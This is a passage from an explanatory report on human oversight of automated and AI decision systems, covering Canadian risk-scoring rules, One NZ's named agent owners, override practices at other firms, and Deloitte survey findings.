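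Two other scoring rules can lower a project's level. Earning at least 80% of the points for safeguards reduces the risk score by 15%, which would move a project with 95 points from Level III to Level II. And under the instructions, staff who do not know the answer to a question choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never checked whether people can recover from a decision may therefore score lower than one that has checked and found that they cannot.

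Departments must publish their assessments and update them on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV and for systems that handle many cases. The directive covers classes, modes and scheduled review, but it does not protect staff who overrule a system.

The company One NZ uses versions of the first two measures by matching the human role to each decision's ambiguity and risk. It had more than 50 agents in early 2026, and MIT CISR reports that every agent it deploys has a named business owner who is accountable for the results. For example, the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance specialist supervised it from day to day. The researchers do not report how often staff override the agents or who turns out to be right.

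Other companies have adopted individual measures. According to Deloitte, the software company Atlassian regularly reconsiders which decisions AI should handle, and the insurer Liberty Mutual lets its claims adjusters override AI suggestions. Deloitte also recommends logging every disagreement between people and AI, but it gives no figures on how many companies do so.

Deloitte's 2026 *Global Human Capital Trends* survey covered more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries. It found that 64% called AI and decision-making very important to their organisation's current success, and 5% thought they were leading the way. Some gap is to be expected, because most organisations cannot be ahead of the rest. Respondents were also judging themselves on a topic much broader than human oversight, so the survey cannot show how many organisations use any of the four measures.

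No organisation appears to have adopted all four measures and published the results. Canadian departments must publish information on how effective their automated systems are, so they may be the first to produce figures on what their reviewers catch.
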